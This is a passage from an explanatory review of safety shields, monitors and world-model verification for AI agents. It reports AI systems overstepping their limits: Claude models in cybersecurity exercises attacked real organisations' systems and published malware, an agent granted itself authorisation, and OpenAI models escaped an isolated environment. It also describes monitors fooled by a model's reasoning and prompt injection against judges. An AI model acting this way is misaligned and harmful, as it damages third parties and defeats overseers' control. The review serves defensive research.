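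At the 10% level, the position was one, and the gate using Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. At the 20% level, it missed 13.8% of violations, with an upper confidence bound of 26.4%, so the data couldn't confirm that it met the target. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, with violations that were easier to recognise, a seven-billion-parameter judge calibrated to 10% missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless calls.

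The AgentDojo judges received only the text of each instruction, not its source. Ray tested the value of including the source with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the user had requested one call, and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. The seven-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. A three-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108, where no threshold could have separated the two calls. Text planted by an attacker can also raise a judge's miss rate, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary violations may be unreliable under attack.

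### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Calibration data usually comes from agents that ran without a gate. Ray shows why these logs can't predict how an agent will behave with a gate. Two agents might behave identically until they are blocked, after which one gives up and the other may attempt a new violation. Their unguarded logs look the same, so no statistical method can determine from them which agent will need a second block. Recording new episodes with the gate on helps, though changing the threshold may change the agent's behaviour again.

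Ray therefore ran a Qwen2.5 agent with seven billion parameters through 949 AgentDojo episodes containing planted instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two gates:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 25.4% | 0% |
| Strict (3B judge) | 4 | 18.0% | 78% |
| Lenient (7B judge) | 30 | 24.3% | 12% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of the agent's attempted actions. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its overall effect on attacks could be due to chance.

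Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three areas where attacks had worked and compared each one with and without the gate. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the new successes to blocked calls, which can send the agent down a different path where another attack succeeds. Some of these cases may be random variation, because the number of successful attacks on the unguarded agent fell from 45 to 38 between the two sets of runs.

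A gate that remembers what it has blocked can block fewer harmless proposals under the same risk cap. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, the agent makes a second proposal after a block, and the judge always gives this proposal the same low score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score, but only 2% of the time if the first had a low one. With the total risk capped at 5%, the best gate with memory blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with a fixed score threshold.

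### Helping the agent find another way

Halting is the simplest response to a violation, but in ProbGuard's household tests it ended most of the runs that would have succeeded. Re-prompting preserved far more of them. A gate can also substitute a safe action if it has one available that still serves the task.

Re-prompting works best when the agent can use the reason its action was blocked. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of re-prompting in a simulated military evacuation. A planner has to send an urgent casualty's record to a medical facility as fast as possible, but it has no information about which facilities may receive the record or who must authorise the transfer. When the shield blocks a call, it reports which kind of rule the call would break. If the call would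 break a location rule, the planner tries the next facility. If an authorisation is missing, the planner requests it and tries again.

Without the shield, the planner delivered the record in all 400 episodes but broke a rule in 77.0% of them. With the shield, it never broke a rule, but deliveries fell to 85.0%. The shield refused at least one call in 308 episodes, and in 80.5% of those the planner still found a compliant way to deliver the record. It abandoned the other 60 because it could not reach a permitted facility. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning, and each check took about five microseconds.

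This planner was an ordinary program written to respond sensibly to each kind of refusal. Language models may respond less well. The researchers also tested Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, in 12 episodes per condition. When attacked with planted instructions, the model reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the shield and in none with it. But the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode without an attack and 2.4 with one, so most of the refusals came in episodes that probably needed no protection.

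### Asking a person

If the agent can't find another way, the gate can refer the action to a person. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* describes a system that combines these responses. After a block, it first prompts Claude to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it prompts the user.

People who have to approve every action tend to stop paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts are probably harmless. In the company's controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command disguised as a routine request. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode caught 89%. Asking a person is therefore a much better fallback for a few doubtful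 actions than for every action.

The system also has to verify that an approval comes from a person. In an early version of the evacuation software, the agent could grant itself the authority to release a record and then release it. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation and ignoring any that came from the agent.

### When stopping is unsafe

Halting and waiting for an answer are safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. A car can't stop instantly, so ReGuard takes over the steering. Delay can also harm an urgent casualty. The evacuation study counted abandoned deliveries as correct refusals because the rules were binding, but it didn't measure how the delay would affect the patient.

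When no action meets the risk limit, Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. A fixed response is easy to test but can be wrong in some situations, such as landing a drone that is above a lake. Choosing the safest action adapts to the situation, but it is only as reliable as the world model's predictions.

Software can also be in a state where stopping does harm. An agent may have taken money out of one account without yet paying it into another, or may have updated only half the records in a database. The designer can handle this by including "halt" in the model as an ordinary action and computing where it leads from each state. In the disk example, this rules out halting once only the backup remains, so the fallback in that state must be to restore the files. The shield must also check that a restore will work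 before it allows the deletion.

### Which actions software can undo

Restoring files is a case of rolling back, which would make a missed violation much less serious if it always worked. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can call by whether their effects are reversible:

| Effect | Number of tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | reading from a database |
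| Fully restorable | 31 | saving a version in Git, a version-control system |
| Can be compensated at a known cost | 18 | creating a database table |
| Hard to recover from | 39 | closing a browser tab |
| Irreversible | 115 | changing records in a database |

Of the tools that change anything, 57% are labeled irreversible, but these labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the labels and 67 were stricter.

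An agent can exactly restore an earlier state only if the system has a complete record of that state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An email to a stranger fails the last condition even if the agent can delete its own copy. Changing a database record counts as irreversible by default because the old value is gone, but the agent can restore the record if it saved that value first.

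Rolling back can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had someone else change a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits. Merging the versions instead preserved the other person's change when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, the procedure left the file alone and deferred the decision. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a simple comparison would have reported a successful recovery.

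Even the effect of closing a browser tab depends on the browser and the type of text field. In the tested versions, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost text from a rich editor, which supports formatting.

When an agent can't restore the exact earlier state, it can sometimes compensate for an action, for example by cancelling an order. *POLAR* (2026) describes earlier systems that prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order after a failure. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that this becomes difficult when several agents work at once, since undoing one agent's steps may require changes to another's. Some services allow cancellation only for a limited time, or don't refund the payment. *NaSh* (2025) therefore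 proposes that every service include the conditions and deadline for undoing a call in its response. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it surveys, and that even fewer systems can undo effects on the outside world.

After a rollback, the agent must not repeat its mistake, but it has no record of what went wrong if the system restores its memory along with the environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both but separately keeps information about the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback itself and returns to the earlier state with a lesson about the failure.

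Reversibility also offers a way to decide when to ask a person. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to count how often different policies would have required approval. One policy required it for every action the agent couldn't fully undo and, once the agent had read any data, for sending data to unapproved destinations. This policy would have required 1,904 approvals in 1,209 harmless runs, and it covered the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify that action. A policy that required approval only for high-severity actions would have needed 1,087 approvals but covered nine of the attacks. The first policy's coverage drops to 18 attacks if visiting a web page counts as ordinary reading rather than as a possible way to leak data.

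## Consequences that the model leaves out

The number of attacks that Waghmare and Sufi's approval policy covered depended on how someone had classified web visits. The central objection to the method is that every shield depends on decisions like this. A proof that the agent never enters the failure set is about a model, and it applies to the real world only if the model includes everything that can happen there and the failure set includes everything that would count as harm.

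*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework in which a world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. A worst-case shield is a small example, with the game as the world model, the failure set as the specification and the backward computation as the verifier. The paper's definition of a safe system also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. If feasible, the model should over-approximate them, which means including more than can really happen. The verifier can't check this requirement because it works only with the model.

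An incomplete model can still prevent a lot of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably helped too, but engineers didn't need a model of everything. But unlike a bridge, which has no control over its loads, an agent chooses its actions and may choose exactly the ones that the model gets wrong.

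### Four kinds of gap

A model can miss a consequence because it lacks a relevant variable. In the shared folder example, the model had no fact for the service that deletion would break. The same problem can occur with the car and the cliff. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop on a dry road and 20 on ice. If the model has no variable for the road surface and always uses the dry stopping distance, it gives a safety value of +5 at 15 metres from the edge, but the true value on ice is −5.

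A model can leave out a harmful consequence because it contains a false assumption about the setting. Suppose an agent tests a software update on what its model describes as a copy of a customer database. The model correctly predicts that the update will delete a table, which would be harmless in a copy, but someone has connected the agent to the real database. The designer knew it mattered whether the database was a copy, but entered the wrong answer into the model as a fixed fact.

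A model may leave out how people or other systems react to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver. This suggests a low failure rate, but the estimate may stop being valid if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Similarly, if a shopping agent accepts any offer within its budget, sellers who notice will raise their prices to just below that limit. Records from before the agent's release can't show how people will respond to it. A worst-case shield can handle such reactions if its model lists them as possible replies, because unlike a probabilistic shield, it doesn't depend on how often they occur.

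Even when the model predicts everything correctly, an agent can cause a harm that nobody specified. For example, an agent that has to free disk space could move the files to a public web folder. The files and the backup still exist, so in the disk model this is still state A, the safest state, but strangers can now read the owner's tax return. A broader rule such as "never cause a human to be harmed" would cover this, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that it requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which are hard to write. They suggest using several specifications at once, which helps if at least one of them includes the harm.

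### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which a false assumption about the setting had serious effects. They happened during exercises in which a Claude model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

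The models interpreted their situations differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica, but later realised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not yet investigated it as thoroughly as the others.

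No shield was checking the models' actions against a world model in these incidents, and Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that its released models have, as is standard for such tests. The incidents matter here because a shield could have been built on the same false assumption. If someone had built one from the description in the prompts, its world model would have contained no connection to the outside, so no sequence of actions could have led to the state "outside system damaged". The backward computation would have found nothing to block, and the proof would have been correct for that world model.

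Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. For the September assessment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real, but its behaviour didn't change much. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, but still believes that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

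A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute did not result from a mistake about internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 that access.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose an agent can finish a task in 1,000 ways. The 100 fastest are dangerous shortcuts, and the other 900 are safe. The shield recognises 95 of the shortcuts as dangerous and misses five, so it allows 905 ways. An agent that picks one of these at random chooses a dangerous one about 0.6% of the time, while an agent that picks the fastest does so every time. If the designer improves the model until the shield misses only one shortcut, the random agent's risk falls to about 0.1%, but the fast agent's risk is still 100%.

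The agent doesn't have to know about the shield or try to defeat it. The shield blocks the shortcuts that the model correctly predicts are dangerous, so any dangerous shortcuts that remain are ones the model gets wrong. This effect depends on a link between danger and reward. If the missed shortcuts were no faster than the safe routes, the second agent would be no more likely to choose them than the first. Such links are common because precautions take time. Könighofer and colleagues' unshielded drone, for example, settled on the shortest route, which passed close to the buildings.

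The pull toward harmful actions is stronger when no permitted route reaches the goal. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. Still, the difference suggests that training can weaken the pull.

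A learned safety filter can select for errors in its world model. It rates each state by the best available action, so overestimating one action is enough to make the state look safe. Suppose negative values are unsafe and a state has ten actions, each with a true value of −1. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each action has a 16% chance of looking safe, but there is an 82% chance that at least one does.

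Seo and colleagues give an example of such an error. A simulated car has to avoid two areas, but the training data doesn't include the car entering the second one. The world model predicts that if the car drives into that area, it will jump to a safe place outside. A filter trained on these predictions would learn that the car can safely drive into the forbidden area.

### Allowing for several possible worlds

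Conservative over-approximation can protect against missing variables because the model doesn't have to contain the cause of a problem. For example, the four-state disk model lets the environment wipe the backup at any time, which covers a lapsed subscription, a faulty program and causes that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a disturbance that may halve the car's braking force covers ice, oil and worn tyres.

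However, the model has to include the effect. Whatever the designer assumes about the backup, the model can't be used to predict that deleting a folder breaks another service, because its four states include nothing about services. The designer also has to assume some limit on what the environment can do. If braking might fail completely, no moving car on the road to the cliff is safe. As with the online shop, choosing the limit requires knowledge of the real world.

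Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them. With a distribution, the risk of an action $a$ is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) = \sum_i w_i\, P_i(\text{harm} \mid a),$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that world model $i$ is correct. Suppose the designer of a cybersecurity exercise is 99% sure that the network is isolated. Attacking an unlisted machine is harmless in that case but certain to do harm if the network is connected to the internet. The total risk is then 1%, so a shield with a limit of 0.1% blocks the attack. A shield that used only the more likely model would have calculated a risk of zero.

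The probabilities can also change as evidence comes in. If the agent receives a reply that is 100 times more likely on the real internet than on an isolated network, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the agent is connected to the real internet from 1% to about 50%.

If the designer can't assign probabilities, the shield can require an action to be safe in every model in the set. In the exercise, this would rule out attacking any machine that might be real. The agent could do its task only if the designer listed the machines that belong to the exercise, and none of the prompts in the 2026 incidents included such a list.

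Both methods fail if the true world isn't on the list, because strange observations then only shift probability among the wrong models. If every model on the list describes an isolated network, for example, a reply from a real website is evidence for a very elaborate simulation. The internal research model similarly concluded that it was using a replica of the whole internet, although Anthropic attributes this to a biased reading of the evidence.

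### Monitoring the assumptions

A designer can also check the assumptions while the agent is running. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes monitors that check whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment and report anomalies that may affect safety.

This works for assumptions that are easy to test. Before an exercise, a program could try to contact an outside address, and any reply would show that the network isn't isolated. The program would have to repeat the test during the exercise because a connection can change during a long run, and the runs in the 2026 incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

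Passive monitoring is harder because suspicious signs are common. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about one in 52. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. A monitor that halted the agent at every such sign would interrupt much harmless work, so it would need a second stage that can quickly distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

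The monitor also shouldn't rely on the agent's own interpretation. Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But offline monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Separate instances of Mythos 5 that received each tool output without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret it as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. This suggests that a monitor of assumptions should work from raw observations.

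Even a good monitor can raise an alarm only after something observable has gone wrong. If a service reads a folder once a night, the first anomaly may appear hours after the agent deletes it. Cao and Bansal's filter, which measures the world model's prediction errors, has the same limitation. Monitoring also can't detect a harm that nobody specified if the model's predictions are correct, as they are when the agent moves the files to a public folder.

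### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

Seo and colleagues try to act earlier by treating unfamiliar situations as failures. Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent vector and measures how much they disagree. If $g(z)$ is the usual margin and $u$ is the disagreement about the step that led to the current state, the new margin is

$$\tilde g(z,u) = \min\{\, g(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\},$$

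where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose the failure classifier gives a margin of 1, but the disagreement is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.2. With $\kappa = 10$, the new margin is −1, so the state counts as a failure. The reachability analysis then works as before, which means that the filter steers the robot away while it can still avoid the unfamiliar situation.

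The disagreement has to concern the step and not just the predicted state. In the example of the car that jumps out of a forbidden area, the state after the jump looks normal, and only the jump is unusual. The measure also does not include ordinary randomness. If all the networks predict that a block will fall left or right with equal probability, the outcome is uncertain but the predictions agree, so $u$ is low.

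The researchers set the threshold using conformal calibration on recordings held out of training. These recordings come from the same source as the training data, because nobody has a representative sample of situations that have never come up. The calibration therefore limits false alarms by ensuring that the filter classifies most familiar steps as familiar, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar hazard.

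Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one test, a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga, and the training data contained few of the ways the tower can fall. They report that the filter detected risky situations early and prevented failures despite the limited data. But as Cao and Bansal's car test showed, networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong prediction. The value function is another source of error. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* uses a vector of 544 numbers in one experiment, which is too many to compute the value function exactly.

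It isn't clear how well this would work for an agent on the web, where almost every page is new in some respect. The filter would keep stopping the agent if the threshold were low, and might miss the differences that matter if it were high. The filter also might not have helped in the cybersecurity tests, where the danger was that the websites were real, because real websites are familiar to a network trained on text from the internet.

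### Restricting the agent to a world that can be modelled

A designer can restrict the agent to a part of the world that the model covers, instead of extending the model to cover the whole world. For a car, this bounded operating domain might be dry roads in one city. For a software agent, it might be a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own copies of files and programs.

Current verification research deals with bounded systems of this kind. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) evaluates its algorithms on machines controlled by neural networks, including a simplified car with four state variables and a simplified aircraft with six. For a third system, a cart, the task is to verify that it stays within a safe region during a specified time interval. The problem statement defines the variables, the region and the interval, so researchers don't have to consider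 what else might happen.

If a software agent runs in a sandbox, the model doesn't have to predict how millions of websites would respond, because the agent can't reach them. The model only has to assume that the agent can't change anything outside the sandbox. Engineers can test that assumption and repair the sandbox if it's false.

The boundary can still fail. In Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration left it open. Anthropic also mentions OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The software that enforces the boundary is therefore a good candidate for formal proof. It is also much smaller than the internet, and people can choose its design. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system),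 withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

A completely isolated agent is also less useful, since it can't book a flight or answer an email. A compromise is to let it work freely inside the sandbox and open a few channels to the outside, each with the kind of rule check that already exists for tool calls. The world model then has to cover only what passes through those channels, but that can still be a lot. If the agent writes a program in the sandbox and a company installs it, the program's effects occur outside the sandbox.

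### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

*Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up to put ideas like these into practice. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 framework, initially directed it. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

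The agency has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had cancelled the machine-learning part, which was to receive £18 million, because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase, which would have covered applications in physical systems, and shifted the focus to cybersecurity. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

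The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built a library and mathematical models of the processes. Other teams are developing a formal language for world models that soundly over-approximate many kinds of systems, and they intend to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of it. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of these theory projects as closed and others as active.

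ARIA has set aside £20 million for the cybersecurity work, which has only just begun. It plans to fund three to six teams, with about £2.5 to £3.5 million each, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other specialists will then attack the software to test it. As of early December 2026, the agency had not yet announced the successful first-round applicants.

The programme has not yet shown that a gatekeeper can protect people from an agent in an open-ended environment, and the cancelled parts were the ones most likely to show it. The stated reasons for the cancellations were the pace of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so they don't show that the approach failed technically. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now favours bounded systems, where the teams can state their assumptions about attackers explicitly. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs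 easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some researchers argue that no verifier can guarantee the safety of complex AI systems. In April 2026, Hasan based such an argument on the information content of an AI's behaviour, in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than a list of the digits can print them.

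Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy that it should follow as a single string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem concerns any fixed formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. For all sufficiently large $n$, such a system can't prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

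The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for $n$ = 2 million. We could then write a program that goes through all proofs until it finds one for a statement of this form, then prints the string $x$ in that statement. The program has to contain the rules of the formal system, a search procedure and the number $n$. Say this takes one million bits. The program would then be a one-million-bit description of a string that supposedly has no description of two million bits or less. A larger $n$ doesn't help, because writing it down takes only a few more bits.

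The theorem is correct, but the difficulty comes from the second half of the statement. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove that particular strings have very high complexity. A safety verifier only needs to prove $P(x)$, not that a string has high complexity.

For some policies, a fixed verifier can certify every compliant case, however complex, so Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can do this above a given complexity doesn't follow. Suppose a robot's speed must not exceed 30, and the input string $x$ contains the speed and a huge camera image full of random noise. The image makes $x$ enormously complex, but the verifier can ignore it and check only the speed. It can therefore certify every compliant case, whatever the image contains.

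Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. This can make checking much faster, but it wouldn't avoid the supposed limit. The attached proof still has to be valid in a fixed formal system, and if that system can't prove $P(x)$, no such proof exists.

Verification has other limits, such as the halting problem. But the halting problem concerns all programs at once, and engineers can choose which ones to use. They can restrict the design until a proof is possible, as Ray does with rules whose totals only grow. A verifier can also reject everything it fails to prove safe. It will then reject some safe systems, which makes it less useful, but the guarantee still holds for the systems it accepts.
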